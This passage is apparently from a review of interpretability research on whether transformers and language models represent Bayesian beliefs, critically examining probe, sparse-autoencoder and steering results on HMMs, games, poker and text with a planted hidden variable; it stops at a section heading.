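A match between a network's outputs and Bayes' rule is most informative where the training loss did little to force it. Feder and Urbanke apply this idea in *Learning Source Structure* (October 2026). They trained transformers to predict sequences from random sources, each with new parameters, and computed the forecasts of an ideal predictor that is given the family of sources and the prior but not the parameters. They then changed the source and checked whether the transformers went wrong in the same way as the ideal predictor.

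The simplest source is a coin. One transformer learned from coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, and another from coins with any bias between 0 and 1. On new coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the first transformer's total loss over 256 tosses was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the two ideal predictors was 2.290 bits, so the first transformer had learned to benefit from its narrower prior about as much as an ideal predictor would.

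In a larger source, each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of numbers from 1 to 8. The two numbers, $U$ and $V$, follow separate Markov chains, so a predictor can learn two small tables instead of one with 64 rows and columns. Feder and Urbanke shuffled the symbols' names so that the two numbers no longer evolved independently. A predictor that still treats them as independent can never remove an extra loss of

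$$H(U'\mid U)+H(V'\mid V)-H(U',V'\mid U,V)$$

where $H$ is entropy and the primes mark the next values. In one setting this limit was 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the ideal predictor's extra loss was 2.299 and the transformer's 2.309. The transformer had kept an assumption that was right in training and wrong in the test, exactly as a Bayesian with that prior would.

This rules out a predictor that treats the 64 symbols as unrelated, but not every simpler alternative. A program that counted transitions for each number separately, with no prior, would approach the same limit. Another test has the same weakness. Replacing both tables partway through a sequence worsened the transformer's predictions twice as much as replacing one, but Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor that handles the two numbers separately and symmetrically would show this doubling.

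They test more directly whether the transformer uses a cruder method, predicting from overall symbol counts. In their source, every symbol's successors partly follow one shared, unknown pattern, so when a symbol appears for the first time, an ideal predictor can use what followed other symbols. After 64 symbols, in the setting with the most uneven successor probabilities, the cruder method's loss was 0.211 bits higher than the ideal predictor's. The transformer's loss was only 0.012 bits higher, within the margin of error. When the successors shared no unknown pattern, the transformer correctly gave nearly equal probabilities to all symbols, while the cruder method did worse than equal probabilities would.

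When the assignment of symbols to pairs was hidden and changed with each sequence, two-layer transformers did slightly worse than a predictor that ignored the pairs. With eight layers and more training, the loss fell to 0.040 bits above that of a predictor that knew the parameters, close to the ideal 0.038. Feder and Urbanke write that "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation."

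### What looking inside can add

Feder and Urbanke split the ideal forecast into two steps: collecting a sufficient statistic, then turning it into probabilities. For a coin with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the statistic is the lead $d$, the number of heads minus the number of tails. Each head multiplies the odds of the 0.8 coin by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so the forecast for heads is

$$\frac{0.8\times4^d+0.2}{4^d+1}$$

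Two heads give a forecast of 0.765, and so do eight heads and six tails, because heads lead by two in both cases. As with the counting and recording networks, a network that stores only the lead would make the same forecasts as one that stores every toss. A network could also learn a fixed curve from leads to forecasts without representing the probability of either coin.

The reverse half of the two-way simulation test can detect whether a network stores more than the lead. If an edit that raises the lead from 2 to 3 moves the forecast to 0.791, and the forecasts after later tosses are correct for the edited lead, then the network uses the lead. This result would not settle whether the lead or the posterior is the better description, because each determines the other.

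Researchers could test the claim that the network in the HMM wind tunnel runs a recursive algorithm by changing the belief encoded at one step and checking whether forecasts at later steps change accordingly. If they do not, the network may be recomputing its answer from the earlier symbols at each step, as the one-layer transformers of Piotrowski and colleagues do. That could also explain the errors beyond step 20, since attention tuned to short sequences may not suit longer ones.

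## Can a known belief structure expose errors in interpretability tools?

Researchers who already know what belief a network represents can also check whether an interpretability tool finds it. Emneby and colleagues exposed an error this way. Their unpenalised probe decoded the Mess3 belief almost perfectly, but from directions that the network did not use.

Training a probe requires the true beliefs as targets, which researchers don't have for a language model trained on ordinary text. They instead use tools that look for structure without targets, such as principal component analysis, clustering and sparse autoencoders. For a small test network, the true beliefs are known, so researchers can run these tools without the beliefs and use the beliefs only to check the results.

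### Principal components and clusters

Principal component analysis was enough to reveal the belief geometry of one-layer transformers trained on a single process, as Simplex (2025) points out.

Principal component analysis is less reliable when a network tracks several processes at once. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) trained a small transformer on five parallel processes of the same types that Shai and colleagues used in *Transformers learn factored representations*. He looked for the principal components that showed each process best, but every plot also showed at least one other process. Levinson concludes that the network mixes the processes along shared directions, but the analysis could produce such plots even if the network kept them apart. Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, so if two processes occupy perpendicular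 planes and vary equally in every direction, it can't distinguish those planes from a rotated pair that mixes the processes. Shai and colleagues avoided this problem by varying one process at a time, which is possible only if the researcher knows what the processes are.

K-means clustering sorts points into a chosen number of groups. X used it to form the four clusters for his interventions, one for each hidden state. He also counted how often the network moved from one cluster to another and measured the KL divergence of these frequencies from the true transition table. When symbols were informative about the state, the divergence was 0.114, compared with 0.379 for shuffled labels. When symbols carried little information about the state, it was 0.360, no better than the 0.359 for random labels. A linear probe still recovered the belief in that setting, with an $R^2$ of 0.777.

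The clustering missed information in the activations, partly because it assumes separate groups. When symbols give little information about the state, beliefs vary continuously and rarely come near certainty. Even an ideal observer who always named the most probable state would be right only 38% of the time. Running the clustering on the exact beliefs instead of the activations would show how much of the error comes from the assumption of separate groups. The evidence against the tool is ambiguous, however, because the probe did equally well on an untrained network, so it is unclear what the trained network had learned to represent.

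### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation vector $a$ into a list $f$ of activities, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list as $\hat a$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the two steps as

$$f=\sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(a-b_{\mathrm{dec}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat a=W_{\mathrm{dec}}f+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

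In the simplest version, $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f$ is the activity of one "latent", and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. Training minimises

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises total activity, which pushes most latents to zero on each input. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ most active latents.

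The design assumes that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, that each concept has its own direction, and that only a few are present at a time. If so, each latent can come to represent one concept. Beliefs that spread over a plane don't fit these assumptions.

### How one belief becomes many latents

Suppose that a network stores a belief $(b_1,b_2,b_3)$ along three perpendicular directions of length one. Three latents, one for each corner of the triangle, could reproduce every belief exactly, with activities equal to the three probabilities. Their total activity would always be 1. But a fourth latent that pointed at the centre could reproduce the uniform belief on its own, with an activity of

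$$\sqrt{3\times\left(\tfrac13\right)^2}\approx0.58$$

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a belief spread over three states equally well with three active latents, one per state, or with a single latent dedicated to that belief. The single latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. The same is true of every other belief short of certainty, so training has a reason to add latents that each cover a patch of the triangle of possible beliefs, a pattern researchers call tiling. Someone who then examined the latents one at a time would see many separate concepts and miss the belief they represent together.

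Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show this on a circle. They trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents to reconstruct points on it. Each latent covered an arc, and SAEs with more latents tiled the circle more finely and reached a slightly lower loss. They worry that an SAE might use its latents on a few common surfaces and miss rarer concepts. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because a single common surface took up most of the other latents. They don't know whether this happens in practice. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs did not tile. Beliefs vary in this way too, since uncertain ones lie nearer the centre of the triangle, so the circle may exaggerate the problem. Still, Levinson found some tiling in his five-process network,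 where one latent was active near the top corner of the Mess3 triangles and another near the base.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent a surface. It captures the surface if one small group of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions the surface occupies, can reconstruct every point on it. It shatters the surface if different patches use almost entirely different latents. It dilutes the surface if the sets of latents overlap but no small group is enough. In tests on data built from 48 known surfaces, including circles, spheres and flat discs, SAEs captured surfaces best when they used about four latents per input and diluted them when they used more. The researchers then trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. These SAEs diluted surfaces such as the one for days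 of the week, because they needed far more latents to reconstruct them than the surfaces have dimensions.

### A pipeline for reassembling beliefs

Levinson's pipeline tries to put a belief back together from its latents:

1. Subspace clustering sorts the latents' directions into groups, each of which lies close to a shared low-dimensional subspace.
2. For each group, the pipeline sets all other latents to zero and computes what the group adds to the residual stream at each token.
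3. A network called AANet fits a simplex to these points. It learns a set of corners and describes each point as a mixture of them, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. Levinson repeats the fit with different numbers of corners and picks the number after which the error stops falling sharply.
4. Further tests check whether the mixture weights predict the model's output and whether changing them changes its behaviour.

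Bhalla and colleagues give a reason to doubt the first step. In their test on three concepts, they could not tell which latents belonged together from how similar the latents' directions were, but they could from which latents were active together. However, they compared directions in pairs. Two latents for different corners of a triangle can be perpendicular and still lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, so subspace clustering could group them where a pairwise comparison would not.

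Levinson validated the pipeline on his five-process transformer, which predicted the next symbol correctly 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. The pipeline produced a separate group of latents for each process. On held-out data, linear regression from each group to the exact beliefs gave an $R^2$ of 0.89, 0.72 and 0.31 for the three Mess3 processes and 0.58 and 0.55 for the two Bloch Walks, an average of 0.61. AANet correctly chose three corners for the Mess3 groups. The Bloch Walks have no correct number of corners because their beliefs fill part of a disc.

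Levinson describes this as recovery without supervision, but only the individual runs were unsupervised. He tried 13 levels of sparsity on each layer and reports the best setting, which had six groups, one for each process and one for noise. He needed the true beliefs to identify that setting, and these are not available for a language model.

The average of 0.61 also doesn't show how much the tool missed. Linear regression with the true beliefs as targets accurately recovered all five geometries from the similar networks of Shai and colleagues, which suggests that the pipeline caused most of the shortfall. But the network may have caused part of it, since *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* found that even a transformer trained on Mess3 alone seems to settle slightly away from the exact belief. A supervised probe on Levinson's own network would have shown how much there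 was to recover.

### Thirteen candidates in a language model

Levinson then applied the pipeline to Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, using a public SAE with 16,384 latents. He sorted the latents into 512 groups and, in a second run, into 768. Thirteen groups seemed to form a simplex with at least three corners. For comparison, he sorted latents into groups at random, and three of those groups passed the same screening.

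The main test is meant to distinguish a real mixture from tiling. Levinson argues that the mixture weights should predict the model's output better than the best single latent if the model holds a real mixture, but no better if the latents merely cover different kinds of text. He took the 50 tokens whose log-probabilities varied most and predicted each token's log-probability from the weights, then from each latent in the group separately. He counted a token as a win for the weights if their $R^2$ was higher than the best latent's. He ran the test on points near the corners of the simplex and again on points inside it.

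The causal test was to push the model's activations towards a chosen corner, let the model continue the text, and ask a second language model whether the continuation fitted that corner's description. Five of the 13 candidates passed at least one version of this test.

| Group | Latents | Wins near corners | Wins inside | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% | not eligible |
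| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% | not eligible |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% | not eligible |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% | not eligible |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |
| Three random groups | 17–51 | 0–22% | 0% | 0.150–0.358 |

Only one candidate, 768_596, passed both tests, but it was also the only one of the five that was given both. A group was eligible for steering only if the second model could recognise at least two of its corners in ordinary text, and the other four did not meet that requirement. Eight candidates were eligible, and most of their steering scores fell within the range of the random groups.

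The corners of 768_596 seem to stand for text in the third, first and second person. The second-person corner is doubtful because the second model almost never recognised it, even in unsteered text, although 78% of the near-corner points lay there. The clearest steering effects were between the first and third person. Levinson excludes two-corner fits from his search because two corners make a line, which can't be told apart from an ordinary single direction. The weights also predicted worse than the best latent inside the simplex, where a mixture should matter most. 768_596, the one survivor, is therefore weak evidence for a belief over three states.

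The predictive test also does not rule out tiling, although Levinson says it does. Suppose that the corners are three equally common kinds of text that never mix, and that a token's log-probability is −1 in the first, −2 in the second and −3 in the third. A latent that is active only in the first kind explains 75% of the variance in log-probability. The three weights explain all of it, so they predict better even though there is no mixture. A fairer test would compare the weights with all of the group's latents together.

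Levinson calls it his central result that five real candidate groups passed and no random groups did. This is weak evidence of a difference because he tested only three random groups. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, and five of the 16 passed, all three random groups would still fail 29% of the time. One caption also states that a random group passed on interior points, but the text and table contradict it.

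Levinson presents the findings as preliminary. He says that confirming them would require datasets in which the position in the simplex is known, which is roughly what *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* aims to provide.

### Known features without a network

SynthSAEBench instead tests tools on artificial activations, with no trained network or beliefs involved. A program creates 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space, one for each feature, then selects which are active in each sample and adds those together to make the activations. Some features tend to occur together, some can occur only if a broader "parent" feature does, and a few are much more common than the rest. The researcher knows every direction and when it is active, and can check a tool's output against both.

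Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on these activations and measured how well each latent detected its closest feature. They used the F1 score, which is 1 only if a detector never misses the feature and never gives a false alarm. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while supervised probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained information that the SAEs failed to separate fully.

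The benchmark also exposed an error in Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. They reconstructed the activations best but were poor at finding the true features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, the reconstruction improved but the match with the true features got worse. A researcher studying a language model, where the true features are unknown, would have seen only the better reconstruction.

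In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap between reconstruction and recovery. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents to match the 3,200 features in their 100-dimensional data. When feature frequencies varied realistically, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common, so the result depends heavily on the type of SAE and the data.

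They then trained SAEs on real language models with parts of the SAEs frozen at random values. These partly random SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones on standard tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the latents were, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. Good scores on these tests therefore don't establish that an SAE has found the features a model uses.

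Known features can also expose faults in the benchmarks used to evaluate interpretability tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six measures of sparse autoencoder (SAE) quality. Two of them score how selectively a researcher can change a classifier's answers by deleting latents. When 500 latents were deleted on a real language model, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse. On SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, one of the two scores was negatively correlated with true quality when many latents were deleted.

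SynthSAEBench can show exactly which features an SAE missed, merged or invented, but not whether any trained network stores information in directions like the benchmark's. The activations of an HMM-trained network do come from training, but the researcher knows only what the network should represent, not which directions it will use. Researchers can test for tiling only on data that contain a surface, such as the one beliefs form. SynthSAEBench contains no surfaces, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso leave them to future work.

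### What a failure or a success is worth

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a "controlled lower-bound test". Its activations are sums of separate directions, as SAEs assume, so an unexpected form of representation can't explain an SAE's failure there. There is also little reason to expect an SAE that fails on the benchmark to do better on a language model, where the assumption may be false.

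A tool's failure is weaker evidence against it if the tool was undertrained or the task didn't suit it. X found that an SAE made his clustering worse. The divergence from the true transition table rose from 0.221 to 0.258 with moderately informative symbols, and from 0.360 to 0.416 with uninformative ones. But that SAE had only 128 latents and was trained for two passes over about 19,000 activations, whereas Bhalla and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million tokens. Levinson's five-process task may also be harder for an SAE than language in one respect, because all five processes are active at every step, while SAEs are designed for data in which most features are absent most of the time.

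Passing a small test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a tool that would fail on a language model may still pass. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of tools that work on language models pass the small test, and so do half of those that don't. If a tool had a 50% chance of working before the test, failing lowers that to 9%, but passing raises it only to 66%. The same asymmetry holds whenever good tools rarely fail the test and bad ones often pass. Levinson's pipeline passed a test where the triangles were certain to exist and the true beliefs could be used to choose the settings, but neither condition held in Gemma-2-9B.

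## What is gained and lost as the environments become more realistic?

Researchers have built environments that fall between a three-state HMM, where they can compute everything, and ordinary text, where nobody knows the hidden states. In these intermediate environments, researchers still know part of the exact answer. Some studies replace the small network with a pretrained language model, some add decisions, and some use text that looks natural. The table orders the environments roughly by realism.

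| Environment | Data process | Ideal belief | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained on one HMM | known | exact | none to choose |
| Pretrained model reading symbols from an HMM | known | exact for an observer who knows the tables | none to choose |
| Pretrained model reading random numbers | known | depends on an assumed prior | none to choose |
| Language-model agent in a fully visible grid | known | certainty about the visible state | exact |
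| Language model in repeated two-action games | known | exact for a given prior over opponents | exact |
| Language model recommending flights | known | exact | exact |
| Transformer trained on simulated poker | known, as a program | rough estimates only | unknown |
| Small transformer trained on text with a planted variable | known for the planted variable | exact for an observer who can run the text's generator | none to choose |
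| Language model reading stories | unknown | unknown | none to choose |

An exact belief always depends on what the observer knows and which prior it assumes. This hardly matters for a small network trained on Mess3, because its training data covers that one process well enough for it to learn the process's tables, but it matters in most of the other rows.

### Pretrained models reading artificial sequences

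Dai and colleagues gave long strings of HMM symbols to pretrained language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, without training them further. They tested 75 settings, varying how quickly the hidden state changed and how much each symbol revealed about it. As the strings grew longer, the models' forecasts generally approached those of an observer who knew the HMM's probabilities.

Four symbols are too few to identify the tables, so a model's distance from this observer after four symbols is not simply an error. The correct belief depends on the model's prior over possible tables, and nobody knows that prior for a model trained on ordinary text. The problem shrinks as the string grows, because longer strings provide more evidence about the tables.

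For an HMM with three states and three symbols, a linear probe on 243 directions of Qwen-3-1.7B's activations recovered the informed observer's belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onward. In a later layer, the probe's outputs formed a blurred version of the expected fractal. However, there are $3^5=243$ possible strings of five symbols, so any quantity that depends only on the last five symbols is a linear function of 243 yes-or-no indicators, one for each string. A probe could therefore be very accurate on an early layer that only recorded recent symbols.

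Dai and colleagues conclude that the models predict from a short window of recent symbols rather than carrying out optimal step-by-step inference. Their best evidence comes from HMMs whose state changes slowly and whose symbols reveal little, where a long memory helps most. On these HMMs, the model's forecasts came to match those of a simple predictor that adds up contributions from the last few symbols. Inserting that predictor's estimate into the activations also moved the output more than inserting estimates from two rival methods, but inserting the informed observer's belief worked too. These interventions cannot easily separate a short window from a belief that gradually forgets, because the two give similar numbers on most strings. The evidence is clearer for a one-layer transformer that the researchers trained from scratch on a single HMM. It attended mainly to recent symbols, and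 its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor over the last eight.

OLMo-2-1B predicted these strings less well. A probe recovered the belief accurately, but no intervention worked, not even replacing the whole residual stream with the one from a run on another string. Dai and colleagues interpret this as information that the model contains but does not use. That interpretation can't explain a failure at the last layer, because replacing the stream there reproduces the other run's output exactly. Outputs were scored against the ideal forecast, so a failure at that layer means that OLMo's forecast for the other string was also wrong.

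In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used a simpler source. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a comma-separated list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, for example with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's forecast for the next one closely matched the distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations traced a smooth curve instead of a straight line. Varying the standard deviation traced another curve. Both lie on a curved surface that the researchers interpret as a map of the model's beliefs.

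The surface maps forecasts, which contain less information than full beliefs. An ideal observer who knows that the standard deviation is 100 and has seen $n$ numbers is unsure of the mean by about $100/\sqrt n$, which is 32 after 10 numbers and 3 after 1,000. But the standard deviation of the observer's forecast for the next number falls only from 105 to 100. To show that Llama represents a belief about the mean, a researcher would have to find activations that distinguish these two degrees of confidence.

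The experiment also shows how much the ideal belief depends on the prior. Sarfati and colleagues changed the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. Llama's forecast soon centred on 700, although its spread widened at first and took about 300 tokens to settle. An observer who assumed a single unchanging source would average all the numbers. After 100 numbers from the new source, its predicted mean would be only

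$$\frac{1000\times300+100\times700}{1100}\approx336$$

Llama's forecasts are far from this observer's, and they are better. Llama acts more like an observer who allows for changes, and over ten alternating blocks it adapted faster to later switches.

A known target makes the interventions easy to check. The researchers took activations for a mean of 300 and tried to shift the forecast to 500. Moving halfway along the straight line towards the average activation for 700 centred the forecast on 500 but made it much too wide. Moving along the curve kept the spread close to 100. A second method, which followed a smooth path through the directions of many linear probes, also preserved the spread, but only for means between 300 and 500.

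The straight line could have worked. Averaging the log-probabilities of two normal distributions with the same spread gives, up to a constant, the log-probabilities of a normal distribution midway between them with that same spread. If Llama's last layer held exact log-probabilities in linear form, the halfway point would have given the right forecast. The curvature therefore comes from Llama's particular encoding, perhaps including errors in the probabilities it gives to very unlikely numbers.

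### Adding decisions

When a language model acts badly, it may have a wrong belief or it may fail to act on a correct one. Researchers can tell these failures apart most easily in environments where they know both the ideal belief and the best action.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b in a 9 × 9 grid, where it must collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step the model receives the whole grid as text, reasons in words and picks one of four directions. There are 142 possible states, and the researchers can compute the shortest route from each. The set-up follows Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), who, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, decoded maps of a grid from the same model and judged its moves against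 those maps. They argued that an agent with a wrong map may miss the goal while still pursuing it sensibly.

The prompt shows the full state of the grid, so the ideal belief is certainty about that state. If a probe's output is spread over several states, the spread must come from the model's encoding or from the probe, whereas in a POMDP it could reflect justified doubt. Okcu and colleagues analysed 3,194 decisions, probing the last three tokens of the prompt and the last three tokens of the reasoning.

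| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Key status read correctly, new states | 100% | 89.5% |
| Door status read correctly, new states | 100% | 88.6% |
| Exact location read correctly, new states | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Location read to within one step, new states | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Entropy of the decoded belief, all decisions | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Belief–action gap, all decisions | 0.467 | 0.268 |

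The last row measures how much the agent loses by its own standards. Let $q(s)$ be the decoded probability of state $s$, $s_a$ the state that action $a$ leads to, and $g$ a value function inferred from the agent's choices. The gap for action $a$ is

$$R=\max_{a'}\sum_s q(s)\,g(s_{a'})-\sum_s q(s)\,g(s_a)$$

If the best action, going left, has an expected value of 1.2 and going up has 0.7, an agent that goes up has a gap of 0.5. The average gap fell after reasoning, even though the decoded belief became less precise. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the agent's choices became more consistent without a sharper estimate of its state.

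Both changes have other possible explanations. The agent can still consult the grid in the prompt while it chooses, so the last few tokens of its reasoning need not contain its location. Separate value functions, fitted before and after reasoning, predicted 29.2% and 45.2% of the agent's choices in new states, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. A value function that fits the choices better will tend to show a smaller gap, so the better fit may explain part of the fall. The agent's stated beliefs provide separate evidence. In the decisions for which the researchers also had the agent's answers to questions about the current state, its preferred direction changed 682 times during reasoning, but the correctness of those answers changed in only 14 of these cases. In three other decisions, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved towards the wall anyway.

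Changing the words of the reasoning altered the agent's choice more often than changing its activations did. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the second-favourite direction was correct, the agent switched to it in every case where its eventual choice had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. Pushing the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens towards a chosen direction succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random push. Replacing those activations entirely with ones from another decision succeeded in 20.8%. The median piece of reasoning was 1,480 tokens long, so the model still had access to nearly all of the original reasoning.

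In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied games in which the model does have something to infer. Llama 3.1 70B and two other models repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent that picked its own action at random with fixed, hidden probabilities. The researchers used a linear probe to estimate these probabilities from the model's activations, then computed the best reply to those estimates. Playing that reply would have raised the payoff in about 95% of games. Llama's own play covered 34.4% of the distance from random to optimal play, and by the researchers' figures the best replies would have covered more than 97%.

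This gap may have little to do with belief. The opponent's action probabilities can be approximated by counting its past actions, and a linear probe on the visible history estimated them nearly as well as the probe on activations, so the probe on activations may have computed the count itself. The payoffs also make beliefs irrelevant in many games. If all payoffs are drawn independently from one distribution, then in half of the games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the sample prompt that Sobotka and colleagues print, action B yields 9.6 or 7.9, depending on the opponent's action, where action A yields 4.2 or 4.4. Choosing A there would be a mistake that no belief about the opponent could explain. Their test of updating doesn't involve the payoffs. It compared changes in the decoded log-odds between two types of opponent with the changes that Bayes' rule requires, and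 the correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10.

The flight task in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* separates belief from choice more clearly. A simulated user has a hidden weight for each of four flight features, and each weight has five possible values, so there are at most 625 combinations and the posterior is easy to compute. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user preferred. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared two versions of Gemma-2 9B, one trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and the other on the users' true choices. The first agreed with the ideal assistant in 84% of cases, and the second did so in 69%.

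The researchers then decoded each model's beliefs with probes and fed them into the exact decision rule. Agreement rose to 86% for the Bayes-trained model and 78% for the other. The Bayes-trained model was therefore using nearly everything that the probes could find. The other model seems to lose information between belief and recommendation, although the probes were trained on the ideal beliefs and may have supplied part of the improvement. Inserting the Bayes-trained model's beliefs into the other model raised its score from 52% to 61%, still below the 77% that the Bayes-trained model achieved with its own beliefs. So the two models differ both in what they represent and in how they use it. The researchers can make such precise comparisons only because the simulated users always choose the flight with the highest score under fixed weights, which real travellers do not do.

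### Poker

Poker is a game people play, with hidden cards, bluffing and several opponents. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 87 million parameters on more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. Each player has two private cards, and up to five shared cards lie face up. The simulated players bet according to their estimated chance of winning and randomly drawn habits, such as how often they bluff. The network learned to fill in missing tokens in written records of the hands.

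The researchers wrote the simulator, so they know how the data are generated, but knowing this does not give them the ideal belief. Before any shared cards appear, a player's five opponents could hold about $1.2\times10^{15}$ combinations of private cards. An ideal observer would have to weigh each combination by how well it explains the betting, averaged over all the habits the players might have.

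Kamel and colleagues replaced the belief about hidden cards with a single number, equity, which is a player's chance of winning, estimated by simulation. They hid the other players' private cards and trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict equity from the transformer's activations. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with equity, which corresponds to about 35% of the variance. Equity is a poor substitute for a belief about hidden cards because very different beliefs can imply the same chance of winning. Much of it also follows from the player's own cards, which are part of the transformer's input. To show that the transformer infers opponents' cards, a probe would have to predict how equity changes with the betting when the visible cards stay the same.

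A probe could also classify the type of hand a player held, such as a pair or two pairs, with about 98% accuracy. The cards in the record determine the type, so there is no uncertainty for a belief to represent. Both the type and the equity were easiest to decode from early layers, where a nonlinear probe may be able to extract the cards and evaluate them. Kamel and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network and no interventions, so the results are weak evidence that the network represents beliefs about hidden cards.

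They also prove that the probability of any future event is a linear function of the belief, and argue that linear probes should therefore work. This follows only if the activations represent the belief linearly, which they assume. A linear probe for equity would have tested this assumption, but they used a nonlinear one.

### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

Nobody can list the hidden states of natural language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, published in August 2026, Jerpelea avoids the problem by adding one known hidden variable to otherwise ordinary text.

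A teacher, the language model Gemma-2-2B, writes the text while a program adds one of eight vectors to its activations, which slightly changes the words it is likely to choose. Jerpelea selected vectors from a sparse autoencoder that were nearly perpendicular, rarely active together in natural text and hard to recognise from the writing. A Markov chain with eight states in a ring determines which vector the program adds. At each token, the chain stays where it is with probability 0.95 and moves to each neighbour with probability 0.025, so an average stay lasts 20 tokens. The vectors have no natural order, so a network could learn the ring only from how the chain moves.

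The ideal observer knows the chain and can run the teacher with each of the eight vectors. Let $P_j(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ be the probability that the teacher, under vector $j$, writes token $x_t$ after the earlier text, and $T_{ij}$ the probability that the chain moves from state $i$ to state $j$. The belief update is

$$b_t(j)\propto P_j(x_t\mid x_{<t})\sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\,T_{ij}$$

This is the HMM update, except that a token's probability depends on all the earlier text as well as on the hidden state. To keep the update exact, the program recomputes the teacher's activations for the earlier text at every token, without the added vectors. Otherwise, old vectors would still affect the activations, and the next token's probability would depend on the whole path of hidden states. The observer would then have to consider an exponentially growing number of paths.

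Jerpelea trained a 110-million-parameter student transformer from scratch on 400,000 of these documents, each 256 tokens long, then fitted a linear probe to predict the observer's belief from the transformer's residual stream. In the best layer, the probe had an $R^2$ of 0.49 on new documents. The state with the probe's highest output was the true state 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for the ideal observer, who is also often unsure.

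Most of this success does not require learning the ring. Jerpelea trained a control student on text with the same eight vectors and the same average stay in each state, but with random jumps to any of the other seven states. On the ring documents, the probe for this student still had an $R^2$ of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52%, so a student can do fairly well just by detecting how each vector affects recent words. Another control, trained on text without added vectors, had a low $R^2$ but still beat guessing, since the vectors correspond to features of ordinary language.

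Jerpelea attributes the remaining difference of 0.08 to the first student's knowledge of the ring. To test this, Jerpelea compared the two students on each document's first dwell, the stretch before the hidden state first changes. Knowing the ring should hardly help there, because there is no earlier state to reason from. As expected, the two students did equally well.

Knowing the ring should help a lot after a change. An observer who was sure of the old state, and then learns that it has changed, has two candidates on the ring but seven under random jumps, a difference of $\ln(7/2)\approx1.25$ nats. Jerpelea estimates that each token provides only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence, so knowing the ring saves roughly 12 to 25 tokens of reading, about as long as an average stay. It would also be useful to test an ideal observer who wrongly assumed random jumps. Its $R^2$ on the ring documents would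 show whether a difference of 0.08 is most of the improvement available from knowing the ring or only a small part.

Each token provides weak evidence compared with artificial tasks such as Mess3, where the first symbol provides about 0.57 nats with the original experiment's settings. The student must also use most of its capacity for grammar, topics and everything else in the text, which leaves less for the planted variable. The ideal observer has a large advantage because it uses the exact effect of each vector on every token's probability, which the student had to learn from about 100 million tokens without labels.

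An $R^2$ of 0.49 is therefore hard to interpret. The student may update its belief badly, it may update well from imperfect knowledge of the teacher, or the probe may miss part of the belief. On an HMM, a researcher can narrow down these explanations by checking how close the network's forecasts are to the optimum. That check is less informative here, because a small student's forecasts will fall short of the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to the planted variable.

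### The false ring

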